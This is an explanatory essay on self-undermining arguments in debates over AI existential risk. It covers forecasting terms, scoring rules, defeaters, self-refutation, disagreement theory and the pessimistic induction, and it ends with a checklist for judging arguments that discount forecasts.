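# Self-undermining arguments in debates about AI risk and expert forecasting

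## Forecasts, and the arguments for ignoring them

An argument is self-undermining if its premises, applied to the argument itself, remove or reduce the support it gives its conclusion. In debates about artificial intelligence, people often make this charge about forecasts. For example, A says that AI may cause a catastrophe. B replies that such predictions are worthless, so there is nothing to worry about. A answers that "there is nothing to worry about" is also a prediction.

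The answer sounds decisive because B seems to dismiss predictions about AI while relying on a reassuring one. If such predictions are worthless, the reassuring one is too, and it gives B no reason to relax.

But A may have shown less than it seems. B may have meant something narrower, such as that long-range warnings from people inside the industry are worthless, which need not apply to B's own claim. B may also have used "nothing to worry about" loosely to mean "you have given me no reason to worry", which is a remark about A's evidence and not about the future. Even if B's argument does fail, that doesn't support A's warning. Predictions about AI could still be worthless, in which case A's forecast would be as worthless as B's.

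Real exchanges are less clear-cut. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told readers they did not need to worry about that scenario. This is a forecast, but the position of Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, is not quite B's. He complains that nobody has carefully explained how a superintelligent machine with bad motives would go on to kill everyone, and one can say that without holding that prediction is worthless.

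The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, came closer to B. The article appeared under the line that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. A few weeks later, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argued that the proper reply to Coxon and Hubinger should address the industry's framing of the subject, not the probabilities. That headline, which Ball may not have chosen, is itself an unqualified forecast that AI will not kill us all.

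### Who is arguing

In a project published in March 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people forecast, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and sorted them into the "concerned" and the "skeptical". These are convenient names for the two main camps. The concerned think an AI catastrophe is likely enough to need urgent action, and the skeptical think it is not. The forecasts were about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The concerned group put the chance of AI causing one by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%.

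The gap is more than a hundredfold, but even 0.12% is about 1 in 830. Some of the disagreement is about timing. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next thousand years.

A third group, the capability sceptics, expect AI to fall well short of what its promoters or its critics predict, so they discount the promised benefits along with the dangers. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports that Marcus expressed this scepticism about language models, the systems behind chatbots, at a public event in December 2025. He thought these models were not delivering the revolution their developers had promised and probably never would, though some later kind of AI might. Ball also discounts forecasts of both benefit and danger, and is as unimpressed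 by Hubinger's 10% as by the forecast of Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, that AI could end all disease in a decade or so.

People who doubt AI's capabilities can still be alarmed about its effects. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* calls fears of mass job loss dubious but predicts that investors and governments will cause a crisis by overestimating what AI can do.

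One person can belong to two of these groups, because how capable AI will become and how much harm it will do are separate questions. In an older post, *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, Marcus set aside runaway superintelligence as an immediate worry and said he feared "mediocre AI", unreliable software that companies deploy everywhere and connect to everything. In October 2026 he warned on television that AI would kill people and called for regulation (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). A person can consistently expect AI to cause deaths and dismiss the idea that it will cause extinction. The forum essay *Slopworld 2035* dismisses most stories about superintelligent machines, yet describes a future in which AI that is dumber than people destroys humanity, helped along by hype and greed. Plenty of other people expect AI to become enormously capable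 and expect that to go well.

### Forecasts, priors and scores

A forecast is a claim about a future event. It may include a number ("a 70% chance of rain") or not ("the train will be late"), and "it will be fine" is as much a forecast as "it will end in disaster". People make forecasts without noticing. For example, *Slopworld 2035* has the disclaimer "This is not a forecast. This story probably won't happen", but the second sentence of that disclaimer is a forecast.

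In this setting, a probability is a degree of belief, or how sure somebody is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a woman says she is 70% sure her parcel will come tomorrow. She means roughly that she would as soon bet on the parcel coming as on drawing a red ball from a bag in which 70 of the 100 balls are red. She can hold this belief about a single delivery, with no long run of identical parcels to count.

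Ball objects that Hubinger's 10% seems "plucked out of thin air", which he says is not how probabilities work. The philosopher Huw Price (2024) had already answered a version of this complaint in *Big bang, low bar*, using the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986. NASA's managers told the inquiry that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. Nobody had large statistical trials to draw on, but NASA had to decide whether to launch anyway. So a number can be a respectable probability even if nobody has counted cases. Ball's complaint still has some force, because listeners can't check a figure when they aren't shown how it was reached.

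A kitchen renovation illustrates the remaining terms. A couple want to know whether their new kitchen will be ready on time. Their builder looks at the plans, the crew and the order book and promises six weeks. He is taking the inside view, which means judging a case by its own details and causes. The couple take the outside view, judging by what happened in similar cases, when they ask the neighbours and learn that eight of the last ten kitchens on the street ran late. Those ten kitchens are the reference class, and the frequency of lateness among them, 80%, is the base rate.

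The forecast depends heavily on the choice of reference class. If only three of this builder's last ten kitchens ran late, the couple's figure drops from 80% to 30%, although nothing in the kitchen has changed. The choice is harder for AI, because people disagree about which past cases resemble it at all.

Say the couple stay with an 80% chance that their kitchen will be late. This is their prior, the probability they hold before a given piece of evidence comes in. In the third week the builder texts that the cabinets have arrived. Suppose cabinets arrive by then in 60% of kitchens that finish on time and 20% of those that finish late. The news is then three times as probable if the kitchen will be on time as if it will be late, and this factor of 3 is called the likelihood ratio. The couple update by multiplying their odds of finishing on time by 3. Those odds go from 1:4 to 3:4, so the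 chance of a late kitchen falls from 80% to 4/7, or about 57%.

A scoring rule is a formula that grades probability forecasts by comparing them with what happened. The best known is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave to an event and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A neighbour who gave an 80% chance that the kitchen would be finished late scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it is late and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is not.

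A single score says little, since luck plays too large a part, but averages are informative. Take the ten kitchens on the street, eight of them late:

| Forecast of lateness for every kitchen | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.25 |

The forecaster who said 80% scores better than the one who was certain, even though the certain one called eight out of ten correctly, and both score better than the one who said 50%. Another rule, the log score, uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes false certainty more heavily, and a forecaster who gave 0% to something that then happened gets an infinitely bad score.

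Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accuracy, measured by scores of this kind, in short-range forecasting tournaments. They are generalists, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, compared the forecasts of a group of them with those of specialists on questions about human extinction. Nobody can yet compute a Brier score for a forecast about 2100, so people dispute how far a good short-range record carries over to such questions.

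### Two ways to attack a forecast

A forecast is not a proof, because anyone who makes a prediction has to presume that no unknown factor will interfere, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains. Any prediction can fail if that presumption is wrong. Philosophers use the word "defeater" for information that removes or weakens someone's justification for a belief. John Pollock, who did much of the early work on defeaters, distinguished rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones.

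A rebutting defeater is evidence that a belief is false. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field and believes that one is there. The field's owner then tells her there are no sheep in it, which gives her a reason to think her belief is false.

An undercutting defeater is evidence that the grounds for a belief don't support it. Suppose a visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red, and the superintendent mentions that red lamps are shining on them to reveal hairline cracks. The visitor has lost the reason for thinking the widgets are red. But the superintendent's remark isn't evidence that they are some other colour, and they may well be red.

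In the kitchen example, suppose the builder meant to send the text about the cabinets to another customer. This undercuts the text as evidence. Its likelihood ratio drops from 3 to 1, so it no longer counts either way, and the couple return to their prior of 80%. They do not conclude that the cabinets are missing. To rebut the claim that the kitchen will be finished on time, they would need other evidence, such as bare brick walls in week five.

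Suppose a critic shows that Hubinger had no method for arriving at 10%. A listener who had relied on that estimate should return to whatever probability was reasonable before Hubinger spoke, which might be one in ten thousand or one in three. The lack of a method does not settle which, and it is not evidence that AI is safe. Evidence of safety would be, for example, a demonstration that developers can reliably control very capable systems, or a good reason to think that nobody can build such systems.

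The same fact can sometimes both undercut a claim and rebut it. A weathervane that has rusted in place is useless, but one that always points the wrong way is a good guide to the wind once its owner knows about the fault. If people who warn of catastrophe were reliably wrong in this way, their warnings would be mild evidence of safety. Arguments from past failures therefore depend a good deal on whether the failed predictions were uninformative or reliably wrong.

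Price approaches the same gap through risk management. The worse a possible disaster, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, so a person who wants to set a warning aside needs a strong case. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a very crude ceiling on the acceptable risk from AI. If that standard is roughly right, "nothing to worry about" is a far bolder forecast than it sounds. Price considers the objection that, on this principle, a big enough imaginary disaster would forbid almost anything, and replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are nowhere near tiny. That reply works for someone who gives those claims some weight, but B gives them none.

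### The arguments for discounting forecasts

Most arguments against worrying about AI appear in interviews and opinion columns, and philosophers have given them little attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) tries to correct this by setting out three of them as numbered premises and testing each premise. In its reconstruction, critics say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, that guarding against ordinary human failings would deal with the danger anyway, and that humanity will pass many checkpoints at which it can still stop. The paper finds all three arguments inadequate. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development, so the paper is not from a neutral source, but readers can check its premises for themselves.

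None of the three depends on whether forecasts about AI deserve belief. An earlier catalogue, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), comes a little closer to that question. It sorts several dozen objections into six groups. One objection is that superintelligence is hundreds or thousands of years away, which is itself a very long-range forecast. Yampolskiy is concerned about AI risk and compares some opponents to climate change deniers, so the catalogue is more useful as a list of objections than as a judgement of them. Scholars have also begun to examine the other side. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews the unstated assumptions behind claims of existential risk.

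People discount forecasts about AI in several ways. The bluntest argument is B's, that nobody can predict AI, so it will be fine. Others point to past predictions of doom that never came true and infer that this one won't either. Capability sceptics similarly argue that people have overhyped AI for decades, so the latest claims deserve the same discount. Some critics dismiss one group of forecasters, often the engineers, but rely on another, such as superforecasters. Others commonly explain a forecast by what the forecaster stands to gain. Ball, for example, suggests that alarm about extinction might become a kind of salesmanship, although he thinks that many who sound it are sincere. People worried about AI can also be accused of undermining their own case, for instance when they say that no human could foresee what a superintelligent machine would do and also that it would kill everyone.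 And some people refuse to forecast at all but still recommend a policy, such as a pause or a free hand for the industry, which looks hard to defend without some view of what is likely to happen.

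## Ways an argument can defeat itself

The charge that A brings against B is at least as old as Plato. In his *Theaetetus*, Socrates discusses the claim by Protagoras, a teacher of the fifth century BC, that man is the measure of all things. Protagoras meant roughly that whatever a person believes is true for that person. Socrates points out that most people believe this doctrine is false. If all beliefs are true, theirs is true too, and Protagoras has to agree that he is wrong. Later Greek writers called this kind of argument a *peritropē*, a turning of the tables.

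Protagoras could obviously answer that he held beliefs to be true *for* the people who hold them, and that Socrates has dropped the "for". With the word restored, the doctrine is false for the majority but still true for Protagoras, and he can accept that. Plato may have known that the argument was vulnerable here, since he has Socrates imagine Protagoras sticking his head up from the underworld, telling everyone that they have been talking nonsense, and running off again.

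Castagnoli (2004), in *Protagoras refuted*, defends Socrates' argument by giving it a more modest aim. On this reading, Socrates shows only that Protagoras can't maintain his doctrine in a debate with people who question it, not that the doctrine is false. A teacher who can only say "it's true for me" has given his critics no reason to change their minds. The refutation also depends on the fact that somebody disagrees with Protagoras. If everyone had agreed, Socrates would have had no contrary belief to use against him.

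### Mackie's kinds of self-refutation

In 1964 the philosopher J. L. Mackie published a formal analysis of self-refutation, which Brandon (1982) explains informally in *Quantifiers and the Pursuit of Truth*. Mackie studied phrases that turn one statement into another, such as "John believes that" or "I am shouting that". Self-refutation arises when somebody attaches such a phrase to a statement denying that the phrase applies to anything.

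A man who shouts "I am not shouting" refutes himself pragmatically, because the way he delivers the message conflicts with what it says. But he may well have been silent a moment earlier, and he could then have truthfully written the same sentence.

"John knows that John knows nothing" is an example of absolute self-refutation. Nobody can know something false, so if John knows that he knows nothing, then he knows nothing, including that. The sentence therefore can't be true, no matter who says it or how. John may still know nothing, but he can't know that he knows nothing. In another variety of absolute self-refutation, the claim itself can't be true, whether or not anyone knows it. "There are no truths" is an example, because if there were no truths, it would be true that there were none.

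Mackie's remaining kind is operational self-refutation, as in "I believe nothing". Anyone who seriously asserts something, in speech or writing, presents themselves as believing it, so the speaker takes on a belief while denying that they have any. The sentence could still be true of somebody, such as a person in a deep coma. Brandon gives the example of Descartes, who could never coherently assert that he was not thinking. Descartes died in 1650, so it is now true that he is not thinking, and anyone else can coherently say so.

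A claim that nobody can coherently assert about themselves may still be true. The legal philosopher John Finnis, who borrowed Mackie's analysis, wrote that an operationally self-refuting statement is inevitably false. Brandon corrects him, noting that the speaker makes the statement false by asserting it and that it may be true when nobody is asserting it.

Brandon also shows that an argument of this kind usually proves little. Finnis defended the claim that truth is worth pursuing by arguing that anyone who denies it refutes themselves, because asserting anything shows that they care whether what they say is true. But this shows only that they care about the truth of at least one statement, not that they must care about all truths or about any truth outside the matter in dispute.

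Suppose B tells A, "No forecast can be trusted, and AI will be safe." This is operational self-refutation, because B offers "AI will be safe" as something A can rely on, having just said that nobody can rely on a forecast. "It's raining, but I have no reason to think so" has the same fault, even if it is raining. B's statement isn't pragmatically self-refuting, because putting it in writing wouldn't fix it. It isn't absolutely self-refuting either, because every forecast about AI could be guesswork and AI could still turn out to be safe, in which case B would be right by luck.

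Catching B in this mistake therefore doesn't help A learn whether AI will be safe. It doesn't support A's warning either, because B is committed to trusting only the reassuring forecast.

The first half of B's sentence is harder to classify on its own. If "no forecast can be trusted" describes how forecasts have done so far, it is a claim about the past and doesn't apply to itself. If it means that no forecast will ever prove reliable, it is itself a forecast, so B can't ask anyone to rely on it.

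### Faults that look similar

B's two claims can both be true, so B is not being inconsistent, which would be worse. An inconsistent person might say that AI will kill everyone in 2040 and that people will be complaining about it in 2050.

People also confuse self-undermining with the tu quoque (Latin for "you too"), the complaint that a speaker breaks their own rule. If a doctor who smokes tells a patient that smoking causes cancer, the patient can fairly reply "But you smoke", though the doctor's habit has no bearing on whether smoking causes cancer. Likewise, a columnist may write in March that nobody can forecast AI, and in June that the next model will be a disappointment. The June column breaks the columnist's own rule against forecasting AI, but the rule may still be a good one.

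One can tell the two apart by imagining the same argument coming from someone else. If the March column would have been fine coming from a person who never made forecasts, the complaint is about the columnist. B's argument would be no better if anyone else made it, because the forecast is its conclusion. By this standard, quoting the headline "We're all going to die, but not from AI" against Philip Ball's doubts about other people's predictions is only a tu quoque, unless those doubts depend on what the headline predicts. Such a complaint can still have some value. If everyone who recommends a rule keeps breaking it, that is some evidence that people can't follow it.

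An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would establish something plainly false. In the eleventh century Anselm of Canterbury argued that God must exist, because God is the greatest being anyone can conceive and a being that exists is greater than one that doesn't. The monk Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove that a perfect island exists. A modern example is the argument that we can ignore a danger if nobody has calculated its probability by counting cases. By that reasoning, NASA's managers would have been justified in ignoring their engineers' fears about the space shuttle.

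A critic who says that an argument proves too much has to find a case outside the argument that both sides agree about, such as the island. A critic who says that it undermines itself doesn't need an outside case, because the reasoning wrongly rules out part of the argument itself. An argument can have both faults. For example, an argument against trusting anyone's memory proves too much, because people plainly do remember their own names. It also undermines itself if its evidence consists of things the arguer remembers.

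### Borrowed premises

When A tells B "then your forecast is worthless too", A doesn't have to think that forecasts are worthless. A is using B's premise to show where it leads. This is an internal critique, and on Castagnoli's reading Socrates was doing the same to Protagoras. B would be mistaken to reply, "So you admit that forecasts are worthless!" But an internal critique works only against someone who accepts the premise, so B can decide that some forecasts are good after all, and then defend the reassuring one on its merits.

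A sceptic who thinks all AI forecasting is guesswork can also use internal critique, telling a believer in trend lines, "By your own trend lines, the dangerous systems are fifty years away." This is legitimate as long as the sceptic doesn't adopt the conclusion. A sceptic who goes on to tell the public that dangerous systems *are* fifty years away is relying on the trend lines and has to defend them.

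The sceptic Sextus Empiricus, a physician who wrote in about 200 AD, collected arguments that there is no such thing as proof. His opponents asked whether these arguments were proofs. If they were, proof exists, and if they weren't, nobody had reason to accept them. Sextus replied that the arguments were like a purgative drug, which flushes itself out of the body along with whatever it was meant to remove. He also compared them to a ladder that a man kicks over once he has climbed it.

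This makes sense as an internal critique, though it sounds like a dodge. Sextus's opponents trust proof, and he uses their own standards to construct a proof that there are no proofs. That leaves them with a problem, and he doesn't have to vouch for any of the steps. He doesn't need the argument afterwards either, because he wants to end up with no opinion on the matter, and then he would have nothing to support.

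Somebody who doubts all forecasts about AI could do the same and end up with no view about how AI will turn out. B can't, because B wants to keep the forecast that AI will be safe, and doubting all forecasts means giving up that one too.

### Methods that recommend their rivals

A method for forming beliefs can have a similar defect. In a 1971 paper, the philosopher David Lewis compared inductive methods, which are rules for learning from experience, to consumer magazines. *How to disagree about how to disagree* (Elga 2010), a chapter in Feldman and Warfield's collection *Disagreement*, builds on the comparison.

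Suppose that *Consumer Reports*, an American magazine that tests household goods, also rates consumer magazines. It tells its readers to buy only toaster X, while *Smart Shopper* tells its readers to buy only toaster Y. Then *Consumer Reports* publishes an article calling itself worthless and urging everyone to follow *Smart Shopper*. A loyal reader of *Consumer Reports* should now buy only X, because the magazine recommends it, and only Y, because the magazine recommends following *Smart Shopper*.

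Elga then replaces the magazines with two inductive methods, M and N. An inductive method specifies what a person should believe after each possible course of experience. If someone sees lightning and then a rainbow, M requires belief state X and N requires belief state Y, and nobody can be in both. But M also requires anyone who sees lightning to switch to N. M therefore can't be followed, because a follower who sees lightning and then a rainbow must adopt both X, which M requires directly, and Y, which N requires after the switch.

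Elga argues against the conciliatory view of disagreement, which says that if someone you respect as an equal has looked at the same evidence as you and reached a different conclusion, you should move towards their opinion. This seems sensible when two people disagree about whether it will rain, but people also disagree about the conciliatory view itself. If a person who holds it meets a respected opponent who thinks one should stand firm, they have to move towards the opponent's view and away from their own. Elga concludes that "[c]onciliatory views stand refuted" because they cannot avoid this problem.

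Elga proposes that people should be conciliatory about everything except how to respond to disagreement. This looks like special pleading, and he imagines someone making the same complaint about *Consumer Reports*, which has been scrupulously fair about toasters and cars for twenty-eight years but has rated itself the best consumer magazine that whole time. The editors answer that they have no choice, because they can't present their advice on toasters as good and also say that a magazine with contrary advice is better. Elga thinks that anyone who consistently follows a fundamental rule, meaning one that no other rule governs, must likewise treat that rule as correct.

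Weintraub (2023), in *Who's Afraid of Disagreement about Disagreement?*, objects that the editors still can't simply rank their own magazine first. It should come first only if it does best in the tests they apply to the others, and if it doesn't, it has failed by its own standards. Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, argues that people think about disagreement with the same fallible minds they use for everything else. A philosopher who adopts Elga's exemption has to believe that they are especially reliable on this one topic or that they were lucky enough to get it right.

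Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, gives a more everyday example. Everyone knows that a basket contains two apples, two oranges and no other fruit. One person thinks that there are four pieces of fruit in it, and another, whom everyone considers just as able, thinks that there are five. Two philosophers then disagree about how these two people should respond to each other. Under Elga's exemption, the person who said four should become less confident, but the philosopher with the correct theory of disagreement should not. Weatherson thinks the philosopher has more reason to become less confident, because counting to four is easy and the theory of disagreement is hard.

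The critics seem to be right that consistency isn't enough. Any rule can be made consistent by exempting it from itself, even "never listen to anybody," so the exemption is no evidence that the rule is a good one. An exemption is arbitrary unless there is some reason to think the exempted item lacks the fault found in the others. For example, an editor who distrusts every report phoned in from a certain town, because the line garbles the words, can reasonably make an exception for a correspondent who sends letters.

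B is in a weaker position than Elga. Elga exempts the rule itself, which for B would be the claim that no forecast about AI can be trusted. But B needs to exempt "AI will be safe", which is one of the forecasts the rule is supposed to grade. The editors' reason for always rating their own magazine first wouldn't justify recommending a toaster they hadn't tested. Consistency doesn't require B to exempt the reassuring forecast, so B has to show that it lacks whatever is wrong with the alarming ones.

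### Connie and Steadman

Christensen works through a case in which a person must decide how much confidence to lose in a rule that comes out badly when applied to itself. Connie has thought hard about disagreement, and her credence (degree of belief) is .99 that people should defer to their equals by splitting the difference with them. She then learns that Steadman, whom she considers her equal in philosophy, is just as sure of the steadfast view, on which people may stand their ground. They argue all day, and neither convinces the other. Connie splits the difference, as her view requires, which lowers her credence in her own view to about .5.

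Now she has a new problem. She is only half sure of the rule that brought her to .5. If the steadfast view is correct, she should have stayed at .99, where her own reading of the arguments had put her. A natural thought is that she should mix the two recommendations in proportion to her confidence in each rule. For any claim *p* and two competing rules A and B:

cr(*p*) = cr(A) · A*ₚ* + cr(B) · B*ₚ*

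Here cr(A) is her credence that rule A is correct, and A*ₚ* is the credence she should have in *p* if she follows A. In Connie's case, *p* is the claim that deference is correct. She splits her confidence equally between the two rules, so she gets .5 × .5 + .5 × .99, or about .75.

But if she is 75% sure that she should defer, she hasn't deferred enough. She recalculates with the new weights, .75 × .5 + .25 × .99, and gets about .62. Now she has deferred too much. The next two rounds give about .68 and .65. Each correction overshoots by about half as much as the one before.

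In a blog post in 2007 the philosopher Matt Weiner worked out where this ends. To keep the numbers simple, he had both people start out certain, so that deference recommends .5 and steadfastness recommends 1. Connie can stop when the mixture gives her back the credence she put in:

cr = .5cr + (1 − cr)

so 1.5cr = 1, and cr = 2/3. At that point deference contributes 2/3 × .5, steadfastness contributes 1/3 × 1, and the total is 2/3 again.

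Weintraub defends this solution, using Weiner's more general version of it. If Connie starts with credence *x* in deference and her opponent with credence *y*, her credence settles at 2*x*/(*x* − *y* + 2). When *x* is .8 and *y* is 0, this is about .57. Weintraub thinks .8 is a more realistic starting point than certainty, because philosophers know how often they and their colleagues have been wrong. The drop is never more than a third of her starting credence. So Connie's rule counts against itself, but she can still think it more likely right than wrong.

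Weatherson had argued that repeated compromise over whether deference is correct can't settle at any credence above zero. If two people believe in deference and two don't, the compromise is .5. They then disagree about how to react to that dispute. The believers answer .5, but the others see no reason to move from 0, so the new compromise is .25. A dispute about that dispute halves the figure again. Elga, although he rejects the conciliatory view, had already answered a similar objection about a stubborn friend who keeps insisting that it won't rain. The friend's first disagreement is new information, but anyone who knows how stubborn he is could have predicted the second and third, so they give no further reason to move. The same reply works for Connie, who has learned only that Steadman disagrees and should count that once.

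Christensen accepts that 2/3 is stable but doubts that it is reasonable, because of how Connie must reason to stay there. If deference is correct, she shouldn't be very confident of it, and since she thinks it probably is correct, she concludes that she shouldn't be too confident of it. If the steadfast view is correct, she should keep her original opinion, which was that the steadfast view is wrong. Since she thinks there is a fair chance that the steadfast view is correct, she concludes that she should be fairly confident it is wrong. The more she comes to believe either view, the more strongly she is supposed to doubt it. Christensen blames the mixing formula and doesn't dispute Weiner's algebra.

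Weintraub calls this odd but harmless. Connie lowers her credence only because she has met an equal who disagrees, and a rule about disagreement will inevitably affect disagreements about itself. This explains the first half of Connie's reflections, but it doesn't really explain why a growing sympathy for Steadman's view should make her surer that he is mistaken. The exact figure of 2/3 is therefore open to doubt, since the formula behind it may be wrong. But in this example, at least, a rule can apply to itself and lose only part of its support, and a rule for discounting forecasts might do the same.

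### In defence of modesty

Even if Connie can find a stable credence, Elga's charge of inconsistency remains. Christensen restates it with a philosopher who is deciding whether to believe internalism, a theory about what justifies beliefs. The arguments alone would put the philosopher's credence at .9. Because many able colleagues reject internalism, the conciliatory view requires a much lower credence, say .52. But many able colleagues also reject the conciliatory view, so the philosopher loses confidence in it, has less reason to defer to colleagues about internalism, and should raise the credence again. Applying the conciliatory view to itself therefore leads the philosopher to a credence above the .52 that the view requires.

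As Christensen points out, this argument has a hidden premise, that people who doubt a rule should let it influence their other beliefs less. Without that premise, the philosopher could keep a credence of .52 in internalism while seriously doubting the rule that produced it, which would be odd but not contradictory. Defenders of the conciliatory view can't comfortably reject the premise, though, because they rely on a very similar one. They argue that because doubts about one's own reasoning should affect one's conclusions, people should move toward the opinion of an equal who disagrees with them.

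But the charge of inconsistency also proves too much. Christensen describes a principle he calls Minimal Humility. Suppose I think about a complicated question for ten minutes and reach a conclusion, then learn that many people, most of them smarter than me, have thought about it long and hard and all independently reached the opposite one. Minimal Humility says I should become less confident, which is hard to deny. Yet many brilliant people could unanimously reject Minimal Humility, and it would then count against itself. If Elga's argument is sound, it refutes Minimal Humility too.

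The same would happen to the principle that people should lose confidence in an opinion when they discover that somebody brainwashed them into it, since a person could be brainwashed into holding that principle. The philosopher Bryan Frances noted more generally that any rule of the form "in such-and-such conditions, suspend judgement" faces this objection if those conditions could ever apply to the rule itself. Yet it would be astonishing if no such rule were correct.

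Frances suggested dealing with the problem by following such a rule without believing it, treating it as a rule of thumb that is probably somewhere near the truth. Christensen doesn't think this helps. The colleagues who reject the conciliatory view also deny that it is near the truth, so they dispute the weaker claim too.

Christensen answers that rationality includes more than one ideal, and that the ideals can conflict. One is to take evidence of one's own mistakes seriously, and another is to keep one's beliefs in line with one's view of what the evidence supports. These two usually work together, and jointly they explain why people should be modest. But a person who gets strong evidence against a correct principle of modesty will fall short of one ideal or the other, whatever they believe. Elga would infer that the principle was wrong all along, while Christensen infers that the person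 is in an awkward situation.

To show why we shouldn't give up modesty, Christensen describes a doctor who has made a confident diagnosis. She then realises that she is badly short of sleep, has taken drugs that distort her judgement, and is emotionally involved with the patient. She also learns that many sober colleagues have looked at the same symptoms and tests and reached a different diagnosis. Even if she was right the first time, it would be irrational for her to stay as confident. A theory that allows her to ignore all this has a worse problem than one on which ideals sometimes conflict.

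A drawback of this defence is that if ideals can conflict, there is probably no tidy formula for rational belief. Ordinarily a logical truth deserves a credence of 1, but someone who works through a proof and then hears from an expert logician that it fails may do better to believe the result less firmly, even if the expert is mistaken. That person's best credences won't obey the laws of probability. Christensen also worries that people could use conflicting ideals as a "get out of jail free" card for any inconsistency they like. He replies that these conflicts arise only when people assess their own thinking. That limits the excuse but still leaves a good deal to judgement.

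Others think that the conciliatory view can survive with a smaller concession. In *Conciliatory Reasoning, Self-Defeat, and Abstract Argumentation*, Knoks (2021) formally models someone who faces two disagreements at once, one about free will and one about the conciliatory view. In the model, this person should stop believing the conciliatory view but still give way about free will. Knoks argues that this combination is consistent and reasonable, although it looks odd. Weintraub would have this person first settle which rule to follow in disagreements, as a driver who doubts the brakes should check them before setting off, and then apply whatever mixture of rules results.

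One of Weatherson's examples shows how that mixture would work. Apollo and Telemachus disagree about whether an injured baseball star will play, with Apollo's credence at .7 and Telemachus's at .3. If Apollo were certain that he should defer, he would move to .5. If he is only half sure, the mixture puts him at .6. Weatherson complains that nobody ever had the intuition that one should settle three-quarters of the way towards one's own opinion, and that without such intuitions the conciliatory view has little support. Weintraub welcomes results like this because they mean that people who defer to their equals don't have to suspend judgement on every controversial question.

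There are several defensible ways to keep using a rule that counts against itself, so Elga's conclusion that such a rule must be false looks too strong. This matters for advice such as "be less sure about AI when the experts disagree". Experts may well disagree about that advice too, which is a reason to hold it a little less firmly but not a good reason to ignore the experts.

### The induction from failed theories

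Philosophers of science have had a very similar debate about track records. In 1981 Larry Laudan listed scientific theories that were once successful but that scientists later rejected, including the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston and the theory that light travels through an invisible ether. The pessimistic induction is the argument from such cases that today's successful theories are probably false, since so many earlier ones turned out to be. It is an argument against scientific realism, the view that the success of our best theories is a good reason to think them at least roughly true.

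The pessimist's argument seems to undermine its own evidence. We know that there is no phlogiston because modern chemistry has a better account of burning, and the pessimist concludes that modern chemistry is probably false. But the pessimist can offer the argument as an internal critique, which relies on the realist's trust in modern chemistry. If modern chemistry is true, then the phlogiston theory was successful but false. If modern chemistry is false, then it is itself a successful but false theory. Either way, a theory can succeed without being true. This is a problem for a realist who relies on success alone, but it doesn't show that most of today's theories are false. A pessimist who wants that stronger conclusion needs to trust some science.

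Seungbae Park made a different objection in *A Pessimistic Induction against Scientific Antirealism* (2014). Antirealists, who reject scientific realism, have to explain why science works so well if its theories aren't true. Park counted nine explanations they had offered and raised difficulties for the first eight. By the pessimist's own kind of reasoning, the ninth will probably fail too. An antirealist who infers that modern chemistry is probably false because phlogiston theory was false needs some reason not to make the same kind of inference about the ninth explanation.

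Antirealists have reasons to treat the two inductions differently. Chemists agree that the phlogiston theory failed, but supporters of the eight explanations may not accept Park's judgment that those failed too. An antirealist can also say that the pessimistic induction was about scientific theories, and that a philosophical account of science belongs in a different reference class. That reply has some force, but the realist can then ask why phlogiston and modern chemistry belong in the same class, when today's chemists have far better instruments and far more data. And if philosophical theories do form their own class, with a poor record, realism belongs to it too. At most, then, Park's induction would deprive antirealists of their latest explanation. The phlogiston theory would still be false, and realists would still have to explain why it worked.

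## A test for arguments that discount forecasts

A rule that counts against itself can keep much of its support, as Connie's did, or lose all of it, as B's did. Five questions help determine which will happen when someone uses such a rule to discount forecasts about AI. They are this report's own checklist, not a standard tool of philosophy.

1. Does the argument make a forecast, or need one?
2. Does that forecast belong to the class that the argument discounts?
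3. How much support does the forecast keep after the discount?
4. Does the arguer assert the premises, or only borrow them from an opponent?
5. Does the conclusion need the forecast at all?

The charge of self-undermining fails if the argument involves no forecast, if its forecast falls outside the discounted class, if the arguer accepts the premises only for the sake of argument, or if the conclusion would hold without the forecast. Otherwise the charge is fair, and how much it weakens the argument depends on how much support the conclusion still has after the discount. None of these exceptions applies to B, who believes the premise and whose conclusion is a prediction about AI. If such predictions are worthless, B's conclusion has no support.

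### Finding the forecast

A simple check for a hidden forecast is to ask what the speaker would have to take back on learning that the risk of catastrophe was really 20%. The speaker could stand by "You've given me no reason to worry" but would have to take back "There's nothing to worry about," so the second statement contains a forecast.

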